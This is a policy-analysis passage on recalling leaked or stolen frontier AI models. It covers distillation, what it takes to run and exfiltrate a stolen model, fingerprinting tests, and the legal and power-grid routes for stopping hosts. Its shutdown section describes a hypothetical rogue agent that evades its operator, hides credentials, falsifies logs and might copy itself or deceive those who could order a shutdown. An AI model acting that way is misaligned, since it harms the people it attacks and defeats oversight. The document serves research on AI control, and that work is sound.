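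Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might make in a few weeks. RAND's level 3 measures include a limit on requests from the same credentials, but a distiller with thousands of accounts can stay below any limit that honest customers would tolerate. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from the volume, structure and focus of the requests taken together. A distiller can avoid this detection by buying conversations other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, regards that route as harder to block.

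These are all accusations by competitors, based on logs that outsiders have not examined. In July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the US government made a similar accusation. Lawfare reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot says the model trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Even if the accusation is true, nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of that skill came from distillation and how much from the company's own training.

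Distillation produces at most a partial copy. The new model learns to imitate the answers it was trained on, so if those were about programming, it may learn a lot about programming but little about virology. It may therefore not acquire the hosted model's most dangerous abilities, especially if the developer's filters block the questions that would reveal them. The new model's owner also decides whether to train it on the original's refusals.

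Recalling a model's weights does not affect models distilled from it. Anthropic could delete every file of a model, and another model trained on its answers would work exactly as before. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover some later models of this kind, but they would not bind an independent foreign company. If the owner of a distilled model publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, anyone can download the abilities it gained through distillation. Know-how can also leave when an employee who remembers how to train a model changes jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats protecting such knowledge as a separate problem from protecting weights.

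### Moving and running a model with 1.05 trillion parameters

A stolen or leaked copy is dangerous only if its holder can move it and run it. Mistral says its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters. The file size depends on how many bits store each parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the file is about 1.05 terabytes (TB). A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer those 8.4 trillion bits in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

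To run the model at a useful speed, the holder needs to load all the weights into the AI chips' memory. A common type of server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit model fits with 78 GB to spare. The table shows how this changes if the holder stores the weights at higher or lower precision.

| | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
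| File size | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 525 GB |
| Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 4 h 40 min | 2 h 20 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Time to send at 100 megabits per second | 46 h 40 min | 23 h 20 min | 11 h 40 min |
| Share of one server's 1,128 GB of memory | Needs two servers | 93% | 47% |

Compressing a model to 4 bits usually makes it slightly worse, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy, and people still found it good enough to build on.

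The holder also needs to know the model's architecture. A published or licensed model comes with this information, but a thief might take only the weights. Nevo and colleagues do not expect the missing information to be much of an obstacle, because many employees need to know the architecture, its description is short enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

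### One server against a developer's fleet

The number of people one server can serve depends on its speed, measured in tokens per second. Four tokens make about three English words. In January 2025 Nvidia reported that one server with eight 141 GB chips could run DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters, at up to 3,872 tokens per second. Customers usually get less than a manufacturer's best figure, and a model of 1.05 trillion parameters leaves less memory free, so 2,000 tokens per second is a reasonable guess for the example. If each user receives 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, the server can write answers for 100 users at once.

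Memory sets a similar limit. While the model writes, it stores working data about every token in each conversation. The amount varies between designs, but at 100 kilobytes per token the spare 78 GB of memory would hold 780,000 tokens, enough for 78 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Using 4-bit weights would make room for about 600 such conversations, and chip speed would then be the limit. Since people spend much of their time reading and thinking, a single server could probably support an organisation of several hundred people.

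At 2,000 tokens per second, the server would write about 173 million tokens a day, or roughly 345,000 answers of 500 tokens each. An agent might write a million tokens on a long task, and the server could finish about 170 such tasks a day. Nevo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. If that estimate holds here, a full day would cost at most about $860. At that rate, the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate's whole operation would pay to run the server for more than three years.

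A developer's fleet produces far more. DeepSeek disclosed that its service wrote 168 billion tokens in one day in late February 2025, about a thousand times what the single server in the example would have written. It used an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each. Each server wrote roughly 740 million tokens that day, more than the one in the example, because the company divided the work among many machines. OpenAI is much larger. It said in October 2025 that its API alone processed about 6 billion tokens a minute, counting both input and output. That would probably take thousands of servers like the one in the example.

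If a developer shuts down all thousand of its servers like this while a thief keeps running one, the model's total output falls by about 99.9 percent. This greatly reduces harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice to millions of people. But if the danger is that the model can help someone design a weapon, the thief may need only a few hundred good answers, which one server can produce in minutes. Fraud falls between the two, since 345,000 messages a day is a small share of the developer's traffic but a large criminal campaign.

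A limit on outgoing data could make theft harder. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a server that writes 2,000 tokens per second needs to send only about 64 kilobits per second. Even if the developer allowed each server a hundred times that rate, a thief would need about 15 days to get the 1.05 TB file out through one of them. Limiting each server separately would be much more effective than setting a single limit for a whole fleet. A thousand servers together need 64 megabits per second for their ordinary answers, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the file in about a day and a half.

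Once the file is out, the holder can copy it to more servers, limited mainly by the supply and cost of chips. Using more servers also makes the holder easier to notice. A cloud company may have no reason to look closely at a customer who rents one server, but it will know a good deal about one who rents a hundred.

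## Finding outside copies

Officials cannot stop an outside copy until they know which machine it runs on, or at least who controls that machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that off switches in general work when people can identify the dangerous activity in time and trace it to equipment they can reach. Strong AI systems run across several computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so an investigator who finds one server may have found only part of a copy.

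The search is mainly for public downloads, stolen weights and extra copies customers made of their private deployments, since the companies involved already know about the rest.

| Way of finding a copy | Copies it can reveal | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public listings and internet scans | Cloud partners' services; downloaded or stolen copies that the holder advertises or leaves open to the internet; private deployments left open by mistake | Copies behind a login or a firewall |
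| Test questions sent to a suspect service | Copies of all five kinds, if they answer outsiders | Copies that the holder uses privately |
| Cloud companies' customer and usage records | Copies of all five kinds on rented machines, usually without showing which model is running | Copies on the holder's own hardware |
| Chip location data | The hardware under any of the five kinds, but not the model | Copies on chips that do not report a location |
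| Intelligence and informants | Copies of all five kinds, if somebody knows of them and talks | Copies whose holders keep quiet |

### Public listings and internet scans

Download platforms list the models they hold, including user-modified versions, and hosting companies advertise the models they serve. For an open-weight model, officials could probably find the largest hosts this way within a day. A thief would normally avoid listing a stolen model, although the person who leaked Mistral's model put it on Hugging Face under another name.

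A scan can find some hosts that do not advertise. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, has no built-in password check, so anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can list its models. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every address in IPv4, the older but still very common form of internet address, each day from February 2025 to February 2026 and requested the model list from every Ollama server that answered. They found 16,059 servers on the last day and 152,137 different addresses over the year.

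By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan missed every installation that kept this setting. The scan also covered only Ollama, and it recorded each model under the name its holder had given it, so a stolen model could have been listed under a harmless name.

The addresses also go out of date quickly. About 26 percent responded on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. An official who receives an address on Monday may find nothing there by the following week, and will then need the hosting company's records to learn who was using it. Xu and colleagues found a registered name for 43 percent of the addresses, and 57 percent of those with a name belonged to cloud and hosting companies.

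### How an owner plants a fingerprint

If a service gives its model a false name, or no name, the model's owner may still be able to recognise it by asking questions. The most direct method is to train secret question-and-answer pairs into the model before it leaves the owner's control:

1. The owner writes a set of questions and chooses an unusual answer to each.
2. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers, mixing in ordinary examples so that its other behaviour changes as little as possible.
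3. The owner keeps the pairs secret, and registers them with a timestamping service in case of a later dispute.
4. When a suspicious service appears, the owner sends it the questions as any customer could, and counts the planted answers that come back.
5. If the count reaches a threshold set in advance, the owner concludes that the service runs its model or a descendant of it.

The answers have to be unusual enough that other models rarely give them. But training a model to answer a normal question with a random word makes it worse at other tasks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore chose answers from just outside the group the model was most likely to give, which made them sensible but uncommon. These answers had an average probability of 1.4 percent before training.

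If the owner plants ten question-answer pairs and an unrelated model gives each planted answer 1 percent of the time, the chance of exactly four matches is 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶, or about 0.000002. The 210 is the number of ways to choose four questions out of ten. Higher counts add almost nothing to this probability, so with a threshold of four matches, the owner would wrongly identify an unrelated service as a copy about twice in a million tests.

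If someone has fine-tuned the copy and each of the ten pairs independently has an even chance of surviving, the probability that three or fewer survive is 176/1,024, or about 17 percent. The test fails only in those cases, so it still succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

A lower threshold detects more altered copies but also leads to more false accusations against hosts. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, require only two matches out of ten. This works for them because unrelated models gave the planted answers less than once in 1,000 tries, which puts the false-match rate at about 4.5 in 100,000. At the 1 percent rate in the example, two or more matches would happen by chance about once in 234 tests. At that rate, an official who tested one model on each of the 16,059 Ollama servers would expect about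 69 false matches with a threshold of two, and probably none with a threshold of four.

A host that notices the secret questions can block them, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each question-and-answer pair works for only one test. They planted 24,576 pairs, enough for more than 2,400 tests of ten questions each, in a model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality.

An owner with that many pairs can also give each private customer a differently marked copy, and so trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from. Customers could try to defeat this by comparing their copies and refusing to answer any question on which the copies disagree, so Nasery and colleagues put each pair in the copies of a random selection of customers. In simulations with 2,048 marked copies and three customers working together, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three once each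 copy carried about 500 pairs. This is the most useful form of fingerprinting for private deployments because the developer already knows which customers received copies.

A match might persuade a court or a ministry to act against a company, so it should be hard to fake. Someone who could choose the "secret" pairs after querying a rival's model could claim any model as their own. Registering the pairs beforehand prevents this. Russinovich and colleagues go further and calculate each answer from the questions with a cryptographic hash, a function that nobody can make produce a chosen result.

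A genuine match shows which model a service uses, but not where that model is running. The service may be a reseller that passes every question to the developer's own API, in which case no weights have left the developer's control. The developer can often check by looking for its secret questions in its own logs. If they are not there, investigators still have to trace the service to a server through its internet address, its payments or the company that registered its domain name.

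### How well fingerprints survive fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tuned fingerprinted models and retested them got very different results. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprint pairs in a Llama model, fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions, and found that 77 percent of the pairs survived. Russinovich and colleagues measured how many attempts an owner would need for a 99 percent chance of two matches. After fine-tuning on general instructions, medical conversations or both, the owner would need fewer than ten attempts in 40 of the 48 combinations of model, question type and instructions, and 270 in the worst.

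Rival teams have been less successful with the same methods. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, tried three sets of fine-tuning data on three small models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, tried four sets on one model and recorded only whether the owner could still identify it. *KinGuard* (2026) and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) each introduce a method and compare it with older ones. The latter's watermark gives the model a statistical preference for certain words when it answers questions on a chosen subject.

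| Method | Result in its inventors' own test | Results in tests by other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon but sensible answers | 77% of 1,024 pairs survived (Nasery and colleagues) | About 80% on two models and 9% on a third (Hong and colleagues); failed all four times (Sun and colleagues); none on three models (*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*) |
| Answers calculated with a hash | Survived, usually needing fewer than ten attempts (Russinovich and colleagues) | Succeeded two times in four (Sun and colleagues); erased entirely (*KinGuard*) |
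| Word preferences on one subject | Survived on all three models (*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*) | Succeeded one time in four (Sun and colleagues) |

Hong and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both report that their new methods survived every fine-tuning they tried. Hong's team spreads a coded signature over 192 ordinary questions, each with two possible answers, in 24 groups of eight. The owner can still read the signature if up to eight groups contain errors, which is a sensible way to handle the loss of individual question-answer pairs. But the older methods also did well when their inventors tested them. Inventors know how to tune their own method and may run a competitor's with its default settings, so there is little reason to treat the new methods differently until another team tests them.

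The results also weaken the coin-toss calculation, which assumed that fine-tuning erases each pair independently. In Hong's tests, an older method kept 70 to 80 percent of its success rate on one model and dropped to zero on the other two. If half of all fine-tuned copies lost every pair and the other half lost none, the owner would succeed 50 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, and planting more pairs of the same kind would not help.

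These experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters, less than a seventieth the size of Mistral Large 4, and mostly tested ordinary fine-tuning by someone who was not trying to avoid detection. Officials should therefore treat a match as good evidence that a service is running a copy, and a failure to match as very weak evidence that it is not.

A fingerprint can occasionally pass to a distilled model. Sun and colleagues trained a model to use particular grammatical structures when stating its conclusions to mathematics problems. They then trained a second model on 1,000 answers, of which 50 were the first model's answers to mathematics problems. The second model used the structures in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the threshold of 22, but the test failed when none of the training answers concerned mathematics. A match may therefore mean that someone trained a model on the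 owner's answers without ever having the weights, and a government that treated it as proof that the weights were stolen could accuse the wrong company.

### Recognising a model without planted pairs

Owners must plant the pairs before the copy leaves their control, and many models already in circulation have none. For those models, investigators can look for distinctive patterns that come from ordinary training. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that asks for one-word answers, such as a colour or a fruit. Most models give similar answers, but each has some odd ones that it repeats. With forty answers, the test identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5 percent of the time.

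Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by testing it on facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it tends to make the same mistakes each time. They checked 28 services on six platforms and found that seven did not behave like the model they claimed to offer. Once they had a reference for a model, a check cost about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra. They designed the check to protect customers from sellers who substitute a cheaper model, but it could also help officials look for a banned model offered under another name.

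An error rate of 7.5 percent is acceptable for choosing which services to investigate, but much too high for shutting one down. The right model also has to be among the candidates. If a stolen model was never released, officials need its owner to supply a reference for comparison. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) notes that some identification methods also need the reference model's weights, which officials would have to get from the owner too.

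All of these tests work only on copies that answer questions from outsiders, such as those whose operators sell access. They can't find a stolen model that a thief runs for a small group or quietly uses in an attack, a leaked copy that a company uses as an internal assistant, or a downloaded model that a hobbyist runs at home.

### Cloud records, chips and informants

If a private copy runs on a rented machine, the cloud company may be able to help find it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' possible role in AI regulation, notes that they already collect many kinds of records about customers and their activities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes rules modelled on those for banks. Cloud companies would ask anyone renting a very large amount of computing power what it was for and whether they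 were subletting it. They would then watch for use that did not fit the answers, and share information with one another about customers who tried to evade the checks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work on cooperative clouds. But nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer splits the training between several cloud companies. A customer refused by one company can also spread the work across other companies or countries.

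A copy of a model running on one rented server is hard to find because it looks like any other business's chatbot. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers running chatbots, and one of them is using stolen weights. A check that always flagged that customer and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would still produce about 100 false leads. To find out which model each customer was running, the company would have to look at the customer's files or the server's memory. Cloud companies generally promise business customers not to do this, and some sell encryption designed to prevent it.

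Records are far more useful once investigators have a lead. If the developer's logs show that its weights went to a cloud company's IP address at 2 a.m. on 4 May, the company can look up the account that was using the address at that hour. This could identify a thief, or a customer who moved a private deployment to machines the developer didn't know about. It would not help if the thief had given a false name and then moved the files elsewhere.

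Location data from chips could show that a server had moved to another country, but not which model it was running. Governments can also look for data centres from outside. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, energy monitoring can detect large clusters, and infrared images can reveal undeclared ones by their heat. A thousand servers would be hard to hide from these methods, but a single server with eight chips would be easy to hide because it draws only around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger.

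The best way to find a copy on private hardware that serves no outside users is usually a report from someone who knows about it. A company that secretly uses a stolen model needs engineers to run it and employees to use its answers, and any of them could report it. Software makers have long relied on such reports, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, offers rewards to people who report companies using unlicensed programs. Intelligence agencies may learn of a theft by a foreign state that the developer has missed, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they know, which makes a public order harder to justify. Neither insiders nor intelligence agencies help much in finding a copy held by one person working alone.

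### The chance that at least one copy survives

If officials remove each of *n* copies independently with probability *r*, they remove all of them with probability *rⁿ*, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *rⁿ*. With 20 copies and a removal rate of 95 percent, that chance is 64 percent. Raising the rate to 99 percent lowers the chance to 18 percent.

| Number of copies | *r* = 95% | *r* = 99% | *r* = 99.9% |
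|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

The removal rate, *r*, depends on both how many copies officials find and how many of those they stop. If they find 96 percent of copies and stop 99 percent of those, *r* is only about 95 percent. Even if every host they contacted complied, *r* would rise only to 96 percent. The formula assumes that nobody makes new copies in the meantime.

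The 64 percent figure also depends on each removal succeeding or failing independently, which is often not the case. If one hosting company held all 20 copies and had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that any copy survived would fall to 5 percent, but a refusal would leave all 20 running. On average, one copy survives in both cases.

Some copies are also harder to remove than others. Suppose 19 of the 20 holders are companies that would each delete the model with 99 percent probability, and the last is a thief whom officials have a 30 percent chance of stopping. The average removal rate is about 95.5 percent, which would give a 60 percent chance of a survivor under the simple formula. The actual chance is 75 percent, and the thief's copy is the most likely to survive. If removals are independent, uneven rates always make complete removal less likely than an even rate with the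 same average.

### The computing capacity left to the survivors

A count of copies gives a laptop and a data centre equal weight, so a second measure is the computing capacity on which the surviving copies can run. If one company serves a model from 1,000 servers and 19 other people each run it on one similar server, closing the company's service removes only one of the 20 copies but 98 percent of the capacity.

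Some harms, such as spam or cyberattacks that need many agents working at once, grow with the amount of output, so they depend mostly on computing capacity. For these, officials should begin with the largest hosts, and an incomplete recall can still prevent most of the damage. Help with designing a weapon takes little output, so the danger remains as long as someone who would use the model that way still has a copy. In that case, officials should look first for the most dangerous holder, however small.

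Some harms depend on both whether any copy survives and how much computing capacity is available to run copies. An attacker with one server could find a serious flaw in widely used software, but would need more servers to search thousands of programs quickly. For a model acting without human control, the survival of one copy with access to money or stolen accounts could matter more than its initial capacity, because it might rent more machines itself.

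## Ordering hosts, networks and power suppliers to act

After investigators identify the machine running an outside copy, someone still has to stop it. People often suggest cutting off the electricity as a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully. It lists a power cut as the last of six escalating steps.

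| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials (passwords, access tokens and accounts) | The developer and the cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on hardware that the developer does not control |
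| 4. Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond, or has itself lost control to the system |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the network | The companies that carry traffic to and from the building | Officials must reach many companies, one missed line is enough to fail, and the available laws are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

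Later steps, such as cutting off power, are blunter and disrupt more people. A developer can shut down one model and leave its others running, but a utility that disconnects a data centre cuts off everyone who uses it. The single server that a stolen frontier model needs would account for about one three-thousandth of the load of a 30-megawatt data centre, and the rest might belong to hospitals and banks.

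Agents have already exposed weaknesses in the early steps. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents in tests can get around monitoring, and agents that acquired credentials their operators did not know about. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began work on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. These would save the time that people need to agree on a shutdown, but they would work only on systems OpenAI controls. For an outside copy, the useful steps start with whoever runs the machine.

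### A rogue agent that its developer cannot stop

Colgan and colleagues describe a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They do not base their case on a threat to civilisation because they expect that officials would quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that extreme.

A medium-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model for private deployment and fine-tunes them to build an agent for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, whose owner supplies space, power and network connections to many customers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to stop the agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials through the firm's billing relationship, so nobody has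 a complete list of what it can get into. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The firm could end this by switching off its servers, and would probably do so once it understood what was happening. But from its own evidence, the agent would appear to be behaving normally. Officials would be asking it to shut down a commercial product based on outsiders' claims, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to wait.

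Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the steps before a power cut might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so the failures are not independent.

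The paper defines loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results, following a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse by a person, where there is still an owner whom officials can order to act. Such orders can reach a licensed customer, but are much less likely to reach a thief in hiding.

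The scenario also assumes that the agent cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, and that cutting the power probably won't work if an agent can restart elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. An agent that had to move its own weights might need a few hours to send them, but officials would probably need longer to get a contested court order.

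The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent physically runs, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which laws apply and which institutions should act. Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies refuse to help, the realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that grid rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

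Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism. In the Brown scenario, an order would not bind the colocation operator, and it would bind the firm only if its agent had passed the bill's revenue test.

### Legal tools against a known host

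A data-centre operator or cloud company can cut off one customer without affecting the others, so its help is more useful than a utility's. If it refuses, someone needs a legal right to force it, and most existing rights of this kind belong to the model's owner.

A copyright notice is usually the owner's quickest way to get files removed from a site that stores them for its users. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, such a site can avoid liability for infringing uploads if it removes them promptly after the copyright owner notifies it. The process doesn't involve a judge, and Meta used it to get GitHub to remove a LLaMA download script within a day. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site generally has to restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

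It is doubtful that US copyright covers model weights, because the law protects works by human authors and an automated process calculates the weights. Sites often comply with takedown requests anyway, because removing a file costs them less than a lawsuit. Copyright gives an owner almost no help with an open-weight model, since the licence already allows copying. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers of open models use, makes its permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so a developer that regretted a release could not use copyright to undo it.

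Trade-secret law offers a stronger remedy for stolen weights. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US judge can order marshals to seize property without first hearing from the other side, if that is necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. The owner must show, among other things, that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, and that the other party would evade an ordinary injunction and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The owner must also identify what the marshals should take and, as far as reasonably possible, its location. A judge could grant the order on the day of the request and must hold a hearing within seven days of granting it.

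Seizure could work against a thief who keeps the stolen copy on a server in an office, but not against one who rents a server, because the person accused of the theft must have actual possession of the property. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2016 report on the Defend Trade Secrets Act explained that the operator of a server on which someone else had stored a stolen secret would not be subject to seizure. The owner could still ask for an injunction against the thief and serve it on the cloud company. Publication usually destroys a trade secret, so if the thief releases the model as a torrent, the owner will struggle to bring a claim against the people who download it.

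The government has its own powers over stolen weights. The Attorney General can seek an injunction against trade-secret theft without waiting for the owner to sue. Police can also get a search warrant, sometimes within hours, if they have probable cause to think a machine holds stolen files. Police often copy data as evidence and leave the original in place, so the warrant would also have to let them take or disable the machine.

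A cloud company can often act faster under its own terms than under a legal order, because it can suspend a customer without asking anyone. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account for failing to remove violent posts. Parler went offline about a day later and came back in mid-February with a different host. It had to move a service with millions of users, whereas someone with one model file could move in an afternoon.

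Sanctions allow the US Treasury to name a person or company and forbid Americans to do business with them. A listing takes effect as soon as the Treasury issues it, and an American cloud company would have to cut off a listed customer. Foreign companies often comply too, for fear of losing access to the dollar. But the main sanctions statute applies only to threats that come at least substantially from abroad, and it exempts "informational materials", an exemption that a publisher of model weights might try to claim.

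The US Treasury has tried sanctioning software that nobody controlled. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and that North Korean hackers had used to launder money. Some of the service's programs kept running because nobody could change them or switch them off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because nobody could own those programs and so they were not property it could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Every copy of a model, by contrast, is on hardware that somebody owns, so the Treasury could sanction the owner if it knew who they were.

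Export rules work best before weights are transferred. The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter to a single company, and it could probably send a cloud company a similar letter about moving a specific set of weights abroad. It would have far less power over an American running a copy inside the United States. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and Commerce abandoned it in May, before most companies had to comply.

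The table gives rough speeds for each tool when everything goes well.

| Tool | Who can start it | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | The owner | Hours to days | Doubtful for weights, and no use if the licence allows copying |
| Trade-secret seizure | The owner | A day or more | Does not cover rented servers |
| Injunction against trade-secret theft | The owner or the Attorney General | Days | The weights must still be secret |
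| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors | Hours to days | Requires evidence of a crime |
| Cloud company's terms | The cloud company | Minutes to a day | The customer can move to another host |
| Sanctions | The Treasury | Immediate once issued, after preparation | Requires a foreign threat |
| Export letter | Commerce | Immediate on receipt | Weak against use inside the United States |

The Treasury, Commerce and Justice departments can therefore act without the developer, but each needs a reason other than the model's danger. Suppose an American company lawfully downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a server in Ohio, and officials learn that the model can help people make a pathogen. Nobody has stolen or exported anything, and no foreigner has to be involved. Unless the company was breaking the law, officials could only ask it to stop. Even SB 1047's duty on computing clusters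 would not have let officials order an operator to cut off a customer.

### Disconnecting a building

If the host will not act, officials could go to the companies that connect it to the internet. A large data centre usually has lines from several carriers, so losing one does not take it offline. All of them would have to disconnect the building, and any satellite or mobile link would have to be cut too. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but no president appears to have used that power against a data centre.

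Disconnecting a copy from the network leaves it running, but an agent without a network cannot send fraudulent messages, attack a hospital or copy itself elsewhere. Engineers can also reconnect it in minutes if this was a mistake. Disconnection does little to stop a person inside the building from getting the model's help with a weapon.

Cutting the grid connection is less effective than it sounds because data centres prepare for exactly that event. Batteries take over at once, and generators start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site power kept data centres running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has provided several examples of the same behaviour:

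- In July 2024 a transmission line failure led to a sudden drop of 1.5 gigawatts in demand as data centres switched to their own power.
- In summer 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. According to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, the data centres that it served ran on backup power for several days.
- In July 2026 a line fault in Ashburn made data centres switch to backup power almost at once, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid, as pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports.

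WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that Virginia's largest data centres used 21.4 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025, which works out at an average of about 2.4 gigawatts.

Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or more and arrange further deliveries, so officials who wanted to cut all power to a building would also have to stop the deliveries. In two days, a connection of one gigabit per second could send out a 1.05-terabyte model about 20 times. Officials who intend to cut the power should therefore cut the network first.

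Some data centres need little power from a utility, so officials could not shut them down through the grid. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) describes a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers a data centre behind xAI's Grok models. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The same article cites an insurance broker's estimate that up to 58 percent of demand may have to come from alternative sources if data centres keep expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid.

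Emergency law for the power system is mostly about keeping electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary compel companies to generate electricity or connect their facilities. The department's rules define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", and a rogue AI would not cause one merely by running. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) reports that in November a federal appeals court called the section a narrow, last-resort power and threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open.

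A determined president might still order a utility to disconnect a data centre without legal authority. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used wartime authority to stop utilities from retiring coal plants, which earlier administrations had not done. The Energy Department first ordered a Michigan plant to stay open in May 2025, and the policy lasted about a year and a half before a court rejected it. An unlawful disconnection order might also last long enough to matter if the utility obeyed, but the utility would have to consider lawsuits from every other customer in the building.

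Officials sometimes ask data centres to leave the grid, but to save electricity for other users, not to shut the computers down. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators and free up electricity for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, wanted data centres to supply their own power or risk disconnection at times of peak demand. Federal regulators largely rejected the plan, WVTF reports. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them during a shortage. Similar equipment could be used in an AI emergency if the law allowed disconnection for other reasons, but backup generators would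 still start and could keep the computers running.

Sudden disconnections also put other grid users at risk, because supply and demand must stay balanced from second to second. After the July event, Owens (2026) argued in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that policy must address how data centres behave as well as what they cost. A utility cutting off several large sites would want to do it gradually, which would give an agent running there more warning.

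### Deleting files from other people's computers

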